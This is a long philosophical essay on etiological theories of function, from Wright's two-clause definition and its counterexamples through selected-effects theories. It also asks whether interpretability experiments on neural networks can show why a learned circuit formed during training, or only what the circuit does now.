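# Etiological theories of function, and whether causal dependence separates learned mechanisms from accidents

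## Functions and accidents

Etiological theories of function hold that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping is why there are hearts. ("Etiology" means the study of causes.) Philosophers of biology built these theories to make sense of how biologists talk about organs and traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Larry Wright (1973, 1976) gave the first developed defence of such a theory. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) found that much of the literature since Wright's first article was in effect refining Wright's idea, including work by people who resisted that description.

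Etiological theories start from ordinary cases like those Wright used. A heart pumps blood, and it also makes a thumping noise. A nose warms the air on its way to the lungs, and it also holds up a pair of glasses. A belt buckle keeps a soldier's belt closed, and one day it stops a bullet. In each case, the first effect is a function and the second is something the object merely happens to do.

An effect can be useful without being a function. Stopping a bullet may be the most useful thing a belt buckle ever does, but nobody thinks that belt buckles, or even that particular one, are for stopping bullets. An effect can also be regular without being a function. A heart thumps as often as it pumps, but thumping is not its function. Even an effect that is both useful and regular can fail to be a function, as when noses hold up glasses every day. Effects that do not give a thing a function are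 usually called "accidents", whether or not they are useful. In this technical sense, an accident need not be rare or surprising.

Scientists also distinguish functions from accidents in cases where everyday intuition offers little guidance. Electrical stimulation of certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain can cause rats to stimulate themselves vigorously. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, the philosopher Justin Garson (2016) remarks that, as far as he knows, neuroscientists would not generally count self-stimulation among the functions of that brain region, but would call it a by-product or an accident.

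### What a theory of function has to do

Garson lists three demands on a theory of function, and grants that theorists disagree slightly about the list. A theory should separate functions from lucky accidents, such as noses holding up glasses. It should also make sense of function claims that serve as explanations. When the biologist Tim Caro and his colleagues argued that zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they meant to explain why zebras have stripes rather than being one colour. Biologists do not always use the word this way, but a theory that ignored this usage would be incomplete.

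Finally, a theory should allow for malfunction, in which a thing fails to do what is still its function. A broken arm, for example, still has the function of an arm. Philosophers call functions "normative" for this reason, but the word is misleading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories mean only that malfunction is possible. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, but it doesn't follow that anyone ought to do anything.

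Explaining a trait's presence by its function seems at first to require the future to act on the past, which philosophers call the problem of backwards causation. Garson illustrates it with kidneys in *Function and Teleology*, a survey of the debate. A kidney must already be in the body before it can filter blood, so its filtering seems to come too late to explain why it is there.

It is easy to explain how an artefact's function accounts for its presence. Windshield wipers are on a car because they clear water, and the manufacturer put them there because it already had the idea of clearing water. Thomas Aquinas extended this explanation to living things and concluded that an intelligent being must direct them to their ends. Kant, in one strand of his thinking, also tied purposes to a prior idea, but he held that talk of purposes in nature can only guide research and cannot be part of a causal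 explanation. If these were the only options, a biologist who wanted to leave God out would have to treat every claim about function as a figure of speech.

An appeal to history offers another way out. Ancestral animals had hearts, and those hearts pumped blood. Because they pumped, the animals lived and bred better than rivals whose hearts pumped badly. Their offspring inherited the hearts. So there are hearts today partly because of what hearts did in the past, and every cause in this chain comes before its effect. The trick is that "hearts" names a type. Earlier members of the type did the pumping that explains why later members exist. Garson describes the pattern as a cycle: a thing produces an effect at one time, and as a consequence the thing, or more things of its type, are around at a later time to produce it again. (The explanation doesn't reach the very first heart, which had no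 pumping predecessors. What it explains is why hearts stayed and spread.)

The same history also explains how an organ can malfunction. A failing heart has the same kind of ancestry as a healthy one. Its function depends on that ancestry, not on what it can do now, so it keeps the function even when it can no longer perform it.

All the ancestral hearts that pumped also thumped, so a record of which hearts survived can't by itself show whether the heart's function is to pump or to thump. Pumping is the better candidate because it caused the hearts' owners to survive. A silent heart that pumped would have served an ancestor just as well, while a noisy heart that moved no blood would have killed it. Telling functions from accidents therefore requires identifying which of several effects made the difference to survival, even when those effects never occurred apart.

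Garson mentions a patient whose heart sounds alert a doctor to a life-threatening problem, which the doctor then treats. The sounds helped to save the patient, so they partly explain why this heart is still there, but it would be odd to say that the heart has acquired the function of making sounds. The formula "it is there because it does this" therefore cannot be quite right as it stands, and much of the later literature concerns what to add to it. The most popular addition is selection. On the resulting selected-effects theory, a function is an effect for which selection favoured things of that type. Other philosophers leave out history and hold a causal-role theory, on which, as The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* explains, a function is a role the part plays within a complex system.

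### How a network gets its parts

Like organisms, artificial neural networks have parts that nobody designed one at a time. Engineers choose a network's overall layout and training procedure, but the procedure determines the details, which can include internal structures that nobody planned.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on a number called its *activation*. The weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons, and training changes them. Before training, a large language model typically has random weights, as Trott notes in *How a model got its weights*, and its output is noise.

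A language model's first and longest stage of training uses ordinary text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its error, called the *loss*, depends only on the probability $p$ that it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss for one token is usually $-\log p$. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) stresses that at this stage the procedure does not detect falsehood or incoherence as such. Training often favors true and sensible continuations, but only because they are often the probable ones.

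*Gradient descent* is the method for lowering the loss. For each weight $w$, the computer calculates how the loss $L$ would change if that weight were slightly larger, and then moves the weight a small step in whichever direction reduces the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer changes all the weights together, then repeats the process on a fresh sample of text for a very large number of steps. This clearly resembles natural selection, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) calls one difference crucial: mutations are random, whereas each change to the weights is already in the direction of lower loss.

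Many training runs add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step. In its simplest form the rule becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the decay. Consider a weight that makes no difference to the loss, so that its gradient is zero. Without decay it stays wherever it is, possibly at its random starting value, until training ends. With decay, and with $\eta\lambda$ equal to 0.0001, it falls to about 37% of its size after 10,000 steps and to almost nothing after 100,000. So whether useless leftovers persist in a finished network depends in part on a setting that an engineer chose. This matters a good deal if one wants to infer from a structure's presence that it must have been doing something.

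Mechanistic interpretability studies these structures to work out how trained networks produce their behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out the assumptions that many researchers in the field informally work from. On these assumptions, networks encode internal variables, called *features*, in their activations, successive layers combine features in structured *circuits*, and the circuits together carry out algorithms that people can at least partly understand. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a pattern across many neurons, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The internal sense is the relevant one for questions about function, since these concern whether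 a pattern in the network is there because of what it does.

A *learned mechanism* is a feature or circuit that researchers credit with a particular job. For example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) fully reverse-engineered how small networks learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The trained network turns each number into a rotation around a circle, combines the rotations with trigonometric identities and reads off the sum.

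Researchers usually find out what a part of a network does by interfering with it. They may remove or silence a part of a finished network (*ablation*), push an activation up or down, or swap in an activation from another input. As Williams and colleagues put it, researchers infer the part's role from the effect on behaviour.

### Two meanings of "because"

Suppose researchers find a circuit in a language model that becomes active whenever the model is about to produce French. Increasing the circuit's activity makes French output more likely, and ablating it makes the model's French much worse. Is the circuit there because it helps the model produce French?

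Gradient descent may well have strengthened the circuit because it improved predictions of French text in the training data and so lowered the loss, but the experiments do not establish this. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, discussed nearly the same case, with a single neuron in place of a circuit, in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She worried that the neuron might simply interact strongly with the rest of the model, so that silencing it has some effect, but not the one the researchers imagine.

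A large drop in performance after ablation is compatible with quite different accounts of where a circuit came from. A circuit whose removal harms a model's French might have formed early in training to pick out accented letters, with the mechanisms for French developing around it later. Or it might now do nothing for French. Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, describes how a structure that has lost its use could remain entangled with other parts that generate noise and cancel it. If researchers remove such a structure, the noise may no longer cancel and the model gets worse, even though the structure contributed nothing to the task. This is a possibility, not a finding about French circuits.

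Part of the confusion comes from the word "because", which fits into two sentences that sound alike:

- The model writes good French because it has this circuit.
- The model has this circuit because it helped the model write good French.

In the first sentence, the circuit explains the French, so the claim is about how the finished network works. Ablation is evidence for that claim, though imperfect evidence if Saphra is right about noise. An etiological theory of function needs the claim in the second sentence, where the French explains the circuit, because that claim is about what happened during training.

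What a part does now can differ from what it was selected for. An emu's wings descend from forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but emus do not fly. Noses hold up glasses today, but that is not why noses exist. So we may know what a part does now without knowing its origin, or know its origin without knowing whether it still does anything.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that most work treats a trained model as static, and it treats the question of how and why mechanisms form during training as a separate aim. *Position* (2026) argues for studying training directly and would have researchers ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" Knowing how a model works may be enough for some purposes, such as switching off an unwanted behaviour, but it is a mistake to present that knowledge as an explanation of why a mechanism formed.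 The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* warns that without attention to how a system developed, it is difficult to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis. For example, whether a circuit is there to produce French depends on what would have happened to it during training if it had made no difference to the model's French.

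## Wright's definition and its counterexamples

Hearts reliably make a thumping sound as well as pump blood, but only pumping is their function, so a theory of function has to require more than that a thing has an effect. In his 1973 article "Functions", Larry Wright examined two earlier proposals about what to add, and he developed his own definition in response to what he thought was wrong with them.

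Morton Beckner, a philosopher of biology, added the requirement that the part be necessary for the effect. Because a machine can circulate blood during surgery, he made this necessity depend on circumstances. Roughly, a part of a system has F as a function if, in some circumstances, F happens when the system has the part and doesn't happen when the system lacks it. Removing the heart from someone who isn't on a machine stops the blood from circulating, but it also stops the thumping, so the definition counts thumping as a function too. Similarly, there are circumstances in which glasses stay up on a face with a nose and would fall off a face without one. Almost any effect of a part passes this test in some circumstances.

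John Canfield instead added the requirement that a function be useful. The liver secretes bile, and bile is useful to animals with livers, so secreting bile is a function of the liver. This requirement excludes the heart's thumping, but it still counts holding up glasses as a function of the nose.

Wright's best example against both proposals is an engine in which a small nut works loose, falls under the valve-adjustment screw and happens to correct a badly adjusted valve. The nut's effect is useful, and in these circumstances the nut is necessary for the engine to run smoothly, but nobody would say that adjusting the valve is its function. *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts* (Bourgeois, 2014) gives a similar example. Some astronomers think that Jupiter's gravity has often shielded the Earth by sweeping up meteors, but none of them suggests, except perhaps as a metaphor, that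 this is Jupiter's function.

Requiring a function to be useful is also too strict. Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, quotes Wright's example of a dashboard button whose function is to activate the windshield washer, even if the washer only makes the mess on the glass worse. Wright would say the button has the same function even if the washer left the factory broken and nobody ever repaired it.

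The button and the nut differ in why they are there. The button is on the dashboard because it activates the washer, whereas the nut is under the screw because it worked loose and fell, not because of its effect on the valve. Wright thought that asking for a thing's function usually amounts to asking why it is there, and that Beckner and Canfield had both left this out.

### The two clauses

Wright considered a simple definition, on which the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, but found that it counts too many things as functions. For example, human blood contains so much oxygen because oxygen binds readily to haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells. The definition would therefore make binding to haemoglobin a function of the oxygen. But the oxygen's function is to release energy in the tissues, and binding is only how it gets carried there.

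Wright therefore used two clauses. To say that the function of X is Z means that:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence (or result) of X's being there.

The first clause excludes the nut, Jupiter and noses that hold up glasses, since none of these is there because of its useful effect. It also excludes thumping. The second clause is meant to exclude binding to haemoglobin as the function of oxygen in the blood. Wright holds that the oxygen is there as a result of the binding, whereas the release of energy is a result of the oxygen's being there. Carbon monoxide is a clearer case, since it also builds up in the blood because it binds to haemoglobin but has no function there.

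When both clauses hold, the explanation forms a loop, because the presence of X leads to Z and Z helps explain why X is present. Wright thought this loop distinguishes functions from everything else that has a causal history.

Wright also wanted "because" to have its ordinary causal meaning for both buttons and hearts, even though how the cause operates differs. An engineer put the button on the dashboard because of what such a button would do. Animals have hearts because of what hearts did for their ancestors. Wright deliberately left both engineers and evolution out of the definition. William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart's job is to move blood in a circuit, and he had never heard of natural selection. If selection were part of what "function" means, it would be hard to say what Harvey had discovered. Wright's definition avoids this problem, since someone can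 know that hearts are there because they pump without knowing how that came about.

Broken things pose a small problem for Wright's definition. If a washer button has never worked, activating the washer can't literally be a consequence of the button's being there. Wright clearly wanted such a button to have its function anyway, so "does Z" has to be read loosely. The more serious counterexamples meet both clauses even on a literal reading.

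### Accidents that keep themselves going

Christopher Boorse (1976), in *Wright on Functions*, describes a scientist who builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. After switching it on, the scientist notices a break in the hose and goes to mend it, but the escaping gas knocks the scientist out first, so the break stays.

The break releases chlorine, which disables the only person who would seal the break, so the break remains. If the hose had carried ordinary air, the scientist would have mended it in a minute. The break therefore persists because it releases chlorine, and the release of chlorine is a result of the break. Both clauses of Wright's definition are satisfied, so by that definition the function of the break is to release chlorine.

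Boorse's other well-known case needs no apparatus. A man with little motivation is obese, and his obesity keeps him from exercising. Because he doesn't exercise, he stays obese. The lack of exercise results from the obesity and also helps to explain why it continues. Nobody concludes that obesity is for preventing exercise. (This example is slightly less clean than the hose, since what he eats also keeps the obesity going. But Wright's first clause doesn't say that Z must be the whole explanation, and for hearts it isn't the whole explanation either.)

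Mark Bedau's *Where's the good in teleology?* (1992) gives a counterexample that involves no people. A stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock and lodges there. Because of where the stick is, the water running round it makes a backwash that holds it against the rock. So the stick stays there because it makes the backwash. Godfrey-Smith uses a similar case, adapted from Boorse, in which a small rock in a stream holds up a larger one. The current would carry the small rock away if it weren't holding up the large one. The small rock is there because it holds up the large one, but it has no function.

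In these cases the effect explains why the item is there, as Wright's definition requires, whereas the effect of the nut in the engine played no part in keeping the nut in place. Grim had published counterexamples of the same sort in 1974, and he thought that Wright seemed to recognise their force in a later reply.

How much these counterexamples count against a definition of function depends on what the definition is meant to do. Wright was analysing a concept already in use, so if competent speakers refuse to apply the word to a leak, that is evidence against him. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* instead offers a theoretical definition, meant to pick out a real and important pattern in the world whether or not it matches what people would say. An odd verdict about a leak would not by itself refute such a definition. It would still be a poor result, even for Millikan, because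 etiological theories were meant to distinguish what a thing is for from what it merely does, and a theory that attributes purposes to driftwood fails to do this.

### Getting there and staying there

Wright could defend his definition without rewording it by taking "is there" to mean "got there", rather than "is still there" as Boorse reads it. Releasing gas did not cause the break in the hose, and the stick reached the rock by chance, so the first clause fails in both cases. It also fails for the obese man if something other than lack of exercise first made him obese.

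There is some evidence that Wright preferred this reading. He had included a ripple in a conveyor belt among his examples of functions, but in a note he called this a mistake, because the ripple did not get there as a result of what it does. He would count it only as a derivative case.

But this defence changes what the "X" in Wright's definition refers to. No heart got there because of its own pumping, so on this reading the explanation has to run through earlier hearts, and "X" has to name a kind of thing (a *type*), not an individual (a *token*). The leak, the obesity and the stick each involve a loop within one token. The leak, for example, has effects now that keep the same leak going ten minutes later. For hearts, the loop runs from earlier tokens to later tokens of the same type.

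This gives the first serious diagnosis of what went wrong with Wright's definition, and it also lets broken things keep their functions. Millikan's own theory restricts functions to things with the right sort of ancestry. Godfrey-Smith points out that this restriction excludes the small rock, because it is not a copy of earlier rocks that held things up.

Two awkward cases remain. Someone finds a piece of driftwood on the kitchen floor after a flood and leaves it there because it holds the door open. It is fairly natural to say that the driftwood is now for holding the door open, but it didn't get there because it holds doors, and it has no predecessors that held them. The first corkscrew had no predecessors either, yet it was for drawing corks from the moment its maker finished it. A defender of the type reading can plausibly reply that a person's idea of the effect takes the place of earlier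 examples. But this gives up some of the unity Wright wanted, because the effect now explains an item's presence through its ancestors in some cases and through someone's idea in others.

The type reading also counts some effects as functions when they are not. In a grass fire, heat from the flames lights the grass next to them. The later flames are there because earlier flames gave off heat, and heat is a consequence of there being flames. As with hearts, the causal loop runs from earlier tokens to later ones. But heating is not the function of these flames, because they have none.

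### Was anything selected?

Hearts that pumped well were selected over hearts that pumped badly. The grass fire has no such history, because there were no cold flames that died out for failing to heat the grass. Boorse's hose also lacks one, because nobody compared a leaking hose with a sound one and chose the leak for the gas it released.

Wright remarked in his notes that conscious and natural selection both supply histories of the kind his definition describes, and that selection in this sense, unlike mere discrimination, implies something like an advantage. But he did not make selection a condition for having a function. Selected-effects theories do, and they exclude the leak, the obesity and the stick because selection played no part in their persistence.

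The leak was never part of a population, since there were no rival leaks that behaved differently. That can't be the whole answer, though, because it is easy to add rivals to the example. Suppose a hundred laboratories have leaking hoses, half carrying chlorine and half carrying air. The staff mend the air leaks within minutes, but the chlorine leaks knock the staff out before they can mend them. By evening only chlorine leaks remain, because they have an effect that air leaks don't.

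Now there is a population of variants, some of which have outlasted others because of an effect they had. If a single leak didn't have the function of releasing gas, it is hard to see why it would acquire that function because of what happened to ninety-nine other leaks. So anyone who proposes selection as the missing condition must either deny that this kind of sorting is selection, perhaps because leaks don't reproduce, or accept that the surviving leaks have a function after all. Neither option is absurd, but adding the word "selection" to the definition is not enough by itself.

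### Goals

Boorse instead thought the counterexamples showed that functions should not be defined by their history, and proposed that they are "purely and simply, contributions to goals". He took his account of goals from Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology. On this account, an action is directed at a goal if the goal requires that action, and if the action would have changed as the goal required had circumstances been somewhat different. A woodpecker's search for grubs is directed at a goal because the bird tries another tree when one yields nothing. The break in the hose contributes to no goal of this kind, and it defeats the scientist's goals.

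Grim thought Boorse's account was worse than the one it was meant to replace. His main complaint is that it bases a thing's functions on what the thing contributes at some time or other, when many things have functions they never perform. If an electrician wires a light switch wrongly, so that it never turns on the light, its function is still to turn on the light. Grim also mentions Snowball, a deaf white cat with blue eyes, whose ears are still for hearing. Boorse had dismissed Wright's similar claims about the broken washer as a "curious ruling". But Wright seems to be right here, and a theory of function that can't account for malfunction fails at one of its main purposes.

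Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that accounts of this kind attribute goals to nearly everything. A marble knocked away from the bottom of a bowl in any direction rolls back as though seeking it. The stick may well pass the same test, since a small push away from the rock could change the flow in a way that pushes it back. If so, the backwash contributes to a "goal" of staying put, and the accident again counts as a function.

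The philosopher Ernest Nagel had tried to exclude such systems by requiring that several independent variables control them. Bedau replied by building more complicated pendulums. One hangs from a rubber band whose length depends on the local temperature, and another hangs from a balloon that rises and falls with the atmospheric pressure. In a third, a steel bob swings above a magnet, so that both gravity and magnetism pull it back. He also describes an apparatus in which the temperature, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. Bedau concludes that no amount of added machinery of this sort will give a pendulum a goal.

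### Must the effect be good?

Bedau suggests two ways the marble and bowl could come to have a purpose. An animal might have a marble-like object in a bowl-like organ, which it uses to keep its balance. Or a person might put a marble in a bowl on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. In both cases the marble moves exactly as it did before, but now it has a purpose. Bedau thinks this is because its behaviour now does some good for the animal or the person.

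He applies the same thought to teleology in general, meaning explanation by ends or purposes. Something has a purpose only if the effect in question is good. This condition excludes the stick, because staying against a rock doesn't benefit the stick. It also excludes the leak, because releasing chlorine harms the scientist and benefits no one, and the obesity for the same reason.

Bedau takes "X is good for Y" to mean roughly that Y has interests of its own, that those interests don't depend on the value anyone else places on Y, and that X promotes them or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant presumably has no attitude to water. The vortex in a draining bath also needs a steady supply of water to keep going, but the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex can't be better or worse off. Bedau thinks the same is true of sticks and stones.

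A condition about value can enter the definition in more than one place, and *Where's the good in teleology?* distinguishes three grades. Put in terms of Wright's clauses, they are roughly these:

- X does Z, and Z is good.
- X is there because it does Z, and Z is good.
- X is there because it does Z and Z is good.

The last two conditions look almost the same, but in the last and strongest, the goodness of what X does is part of what explains why X is there. Suppose that Boorse's scientist was planning to use the laser to murder a colleague. The leak now does some good by saving the colleague's life. It meets the middle condition, since it is still there because it releases gas. It doesn't meet the strongest one, because it would have persisted just the same if the scientist had been planning to cure a disease. The strongest condition therefore gives the better result.

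The table below compares each case with the conditions. "There" means "still there" where the case requires it. Only the first effect in the table is a function.

| Effect | There because of the effect | Effect results from its being there | Earlier ones explain later ones | Did better than variants because of the effect | Effect does good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts pump blood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
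| A leak releases gas | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Obesity prevents exercise | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A stick makes a backwash | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Flames give off heat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heart sounds alert a doctor | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The last row, in which heart sounds lead a doctor to treat a patient, is a problem for Bedau. The effect was good for the patient, and its goodness helps to explain what happened, since the doctor acted for the patient's benefit. The case therefore arguably meets the strongest of the three conditions, yet the effect is still an accident. Adding a value requirement to Wright's clauses rules out the stick case, but not every lucky accident.

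The requirement that the effect be good is also doubtful. Wright rejected Canfield's analysis partly because a washer button can have its function even when it makes the windshield worse, and Bedau's condition makes usefulness a requirement again. Bedau could answer that the engineer expected the washer to do some good, or that washers generally do. That would probably account for the button, but it would attach the value to an intention or a type instead of to the effect of the thing itself.

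Bedau (1991), in *Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?*, uses clay crystals to argue that selection cannot take the place of value. On some accounts, these crystals can pass on their flaws as they grow, break up and seed new crystals. If some flaws help crystals to spread more than others do, the crystals undergo something like natural selection. Yet nothing is good or bad for a crystal, and Bedau thinks that the flaws are not for anything. A selected-effects theorist can disagree. If crystals really did vary, copy themselves and spread because of what their flaws did, it is much less obvious than in the case of the stick that the flaws would have no function.

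The usual objection to Bedau is that he puts value into biology. Biologists who say that kidneys filter blood take themselves to be reporting a fact. If their claim also implies that something is good, it seems to depend on a judgement that no experiment could settle. Bedau quotes the philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who held that observers project value onto nature and that without consciousness there would be no good or evil.

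Bedau makes three replies. First, the condition links purpose to value without saying what value is, so someone who thinks that we project value onto the world can say that we project purposes onto it too. Second, the goodness in question isn't moral. Water is good for a plant only in the sense that it makes the plant better off, and it seems that one could find out whether a plant is flourishing by examining it. Third, philosophers no longer agree that facts and values are as separate as the objection assumes.

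The point about flourishing is the most helpful of these, but Bedau leaves open why a plant can be better or worse off when a stick can't. He says that explaining this would take a theory of value. If being better off just means surviving and reproducing, then biologists can say the same thing without the word "good". If it means doing well as a plant, with roots that absorb water and leaves that catch light as they should, then we need to know what roots and leaves are for before we can say what is good for the plant. Bedau anticipated this circularity and argued that it need not be vicious, since two ideas can explain each other and still be informative. That may be true, but a circular account is not much help with disputed cases, which the extra condition was meant to settle. Biologists can study whether zebra stripes are for deterring flies without first settling what it is for a zebra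 to live well. They look for evidence that stripes deter flies and that zebras kept their stripes for that reason.

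## Selection as the missing condition

Bedau tried to repair Wright's definition by requiring that the effect do some good. Most philosophers who wanted to keep an etiological theory added selection instead. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, traces this idea to the biologist Francisco Ayala, who proposed it in 1970. On Ayala's view, honeybees' stingers are for protecting the colony because stingers protected earlier colonies, which helped the bees' genes to spread. The philosopher William Wimsatt considered a similar idea soon afterwards but, like Wright, left selection out of his definition. He worried that stars might seem to undergo a kind of selection, since some last longer than others, and that their parts would then have functions. In the 1980s Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan independently arrived at the selected-effects theory.

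On this theory, a trait acquires a function through a particular kind of history. If Caro and his colleagues are right about zebra stripes, their history went roughly like this:

1. Some ancestral zebras had stripes and others had plain coats.
2. The stripes deterred biting flies, and the plain coats didn't.
3. Because flies bit them less, striped zebras had more offspring, who inherited the stripes.
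4. A zebra alive today has stripes that it inherited through that line.

A small advantage is enough. Suppose a striped zebra leaves $1+s$ offspring for every one that a plain zebra leaves, and that offspring always resemble their parents. In one generation, the striped share of the population goes from $p$ to

$$p' = \frac{p(1+s)}{1+ps}$$

With $s$ equal to 0.05, stripes spread from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. Deterring flies is the function of stripes only if $s$ is greater than zero because stripes deter flies. If stripes also confused lions, and the whole advantage came from that, then confusing lions would be the function. If $s$ were zero, stripes might still spread by genetic drift, which is chance, but they would have no function.

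Selection also requires that the competing variants face the same conditions. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, compares two people trying to lift identical chairs, one of which is bolted to the floor. If only the person with the loose chair succeeds, that doesn't show who is stronger. Similarly, if striped zebras did better only because they lived where there was more grass, this would not be selection for stripes.

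Selection needn't make a trait universal. About 1% of male ruffs, which are wading birds, look like females. Selection can keep a trait this rare if the trait is advantageous only while it is rare. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, therefore holds that a trait's function partly explains why the trait is present in a population at all.

Boorse's leaking hose has no history of selection, because it had no rivals. In the hundred laboratories, the chlorine leaks outlasted rivals but produced no copies of themselves. Whether selection favoured them depends on whether selection requires copying, and selected-effects theorists disagree about that.

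### Families of copies

Millikan's theory requires copying. She gives functions to members of *reproductively established families*, groups of things that resemble one another because they derive from the same earlier models. A thing has a *direct proper function* if it derives from earlier members of its family that had a certain effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. Leaks aren't copied from earlier leaks, so they don't form a family and have no functions, even if they occur in many laboratories.

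Neander defines function more narrowly than Millikan does. For Neander, a part's function is what earlier parts of that type did to help the organism's ancestors or their relatives reproduce, which caused the genes for that part to be selected. Millikan's families can include things without genes, such as handshakes, which people copy from one another.

Neander and Millikan also had different aims. Neander was analysing what modern biologists mean by "function", whereas Millikan's definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O. This difference matters for the problem about Harvey. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) repeats earlier critics' objection that if functions depend on selection, Harvey seems to have identified the heart's function by luck. But people could recognise water long before they knew its composition, and Harvey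 could likewise have had good evidence that hearts are for pumping without knowing what makes pumping their function. Neander could add that Harvey's concept of function need not have been the one biologists have now.

Millikan also allows unprecedented things to have functions. A cuttlefish resting on a patio may show a pattern that no cuttlefish has ever shown. But the mechanism that produced the pattern descends from mechanisms that selection favoured because they hid cuttlefish by matching their skin to their surroundings. The new pattern therefore has the *derived proper function* of hiding this cuttlefish on this patio.

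### Hearts that never worked

On a selected-effects theory, a failing heart still has the function of pumping because of its ancestry. Paul Sheldon Davies, a philosopher of biology, argued in 2000 that this explanation doesn't work. Selection favoured hearts that could pump over hearts that couldn't, so the type that has the function seems to be "hearts that can pump". A heart that can't pump doesn't belong to that type. If Davies is right, such a heart isn't malfunctioning, because it doesn't have the function of pumping.

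Attributing the function to every variant that competed would not help, because the losing variants would then have it too, even though selection removed them for not doing what the winners did.

Davies's argument doesn't obviously apply to a heart that worked for sixty years and then failed. That heart could pump when it formed, so it once belonged to the favoured type, and Davies would need a further argument to show that damage removes it from that type. Hearts that were defective from the start are the harder case. People with Holt–Oram syndrome, which results from mutations in the TBX5 gene, are often born with a hole in the wall between two chambers of the heart. Such a heart still descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping, and it developed in nearly the same way. A selected-effects theorist can classify an organ by its descent and structure, then identify its function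 by what past organs of that type did successfully. On this view, even a heart that never pumped can be a malfunctioning heart.

This leaves the boundary of the type vague. An eye can be so badly malformed that it is just a lump of tissue in the wrong place, and Millikan accepted that no sharp line separates a malformed eye from such a lump. The vagueness seems a minor problem, since it is hard to see how any theory could avoid it.

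### Cheating genes and flightless wings

Selection favours some effects that biologists would not call functions. Some fruit flies carry a gene called *segregation distorter*. A male with one copy would normally pass it on to half of his offspring, but the gene damages sperm that carry the alternative version, so it ends up in 95–99% of the working sperm. Males with two copies are sterile or die before they can breed. The gene survives because of this damage to sperm, yet Buller reports that biologists do not ascribe functions to such subversive traits.

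Godfrey-Smith's solution requires that a trait help the larger system containing it, and that selection favour the trait because of this help. The segregation distorter spreads at the fly's expense, so its disruption of sperm is not a function. Buller thinks Neander and Millikan probably intended something similar, since their fuller definitions mention a contribution to the organism.

Godfrey-Smith also limited the relevant history to the recent past, so that a function is an effect that explains why selection has recently maintained the trait. Selection once favoured wings for flight in the ancestors of ostriches. If any past selection were enough, ostrich wings would still be for flying, and all of them would be defective. García-Valdecasas and Deacon mention these wings, and the eyes of certain cavefish, as traits to which a selected-effects theory might wrongly give functions. On Godfrey-Smith's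 version, ostrich wings lost the function of flight once flying stopped explaining why ostriches kept them, so they are vestigial as organs of flight. They may still have newer functions, since ostriches use them in courtship.

Paul Griffiths, another selected-effects theorist, suggested that "recent" should mean a period long enough for a trait to have begun to degenerate if it had contributed nothing. This period varies from trait to trait. An ability to digest milk sugar could go unused for a few generations without losing its function, because it would not decay that quickly. Cavefish eyes have gone unused long enough to degenerate, so by this criterion they have lost their function.

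Limiting the condition to recent selection creates a problem, however, because recent selection requires recent variation. Suppose that animals without a certain enzyme died out long ago, and that no mutants without it have appeared since. The enzyme is as useful as ever, but there has been no recent variation for selection to act on. Applied strictly, Godfrey-Smith's condition would rule out the enzyme's function as well as the ostrich's.

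### Functions without rivals

Buller's solution is to drop the requirement that selection favoured the trait over rivals. On what he calls the *weak* etiological theory, a trait has the function of producing an effect if two conditions hold:

- Earlier examples of the trait contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing that effect.
- The trait is hereditary.

Together these mean that the trait helped to cause its own reproduction. The *strong* theory, Buller's name for the selected-effects theory with Godfrey-Smith's requirement of a contribution to the organism, adds that there was selection for the trait because of that effect. This requires that there were variants whose bearers did worse. Every function on the strong theory is a function on the weak theory, but not the other way round.

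To find out what a part contributed to fitness, biologists have to work out what it did in processes such as survival, mating and the production of eggs and sperm. Causal-role theorists recommend the same kind of analysis, but Buller applies it to ancestors instead of living organisms. He argues that the strong theory needs it too, because nobody can say that selection favoured an organ for one particular effect without first knowing which of its effects helped its owners.

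The two theories differ over parts that never varied. Suppose ancestral eyes all had the same kind of retina and differed only in their lenses, and selection favoured eyes with sharper lenses. There was then selection for the eye but none for the retina, so on the strong theory the retina has no function, even though the eye would be useless without it. Buller says that functions should "trickle in" from a complex trait to the parts that make it work. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who requires separate selection for each part.

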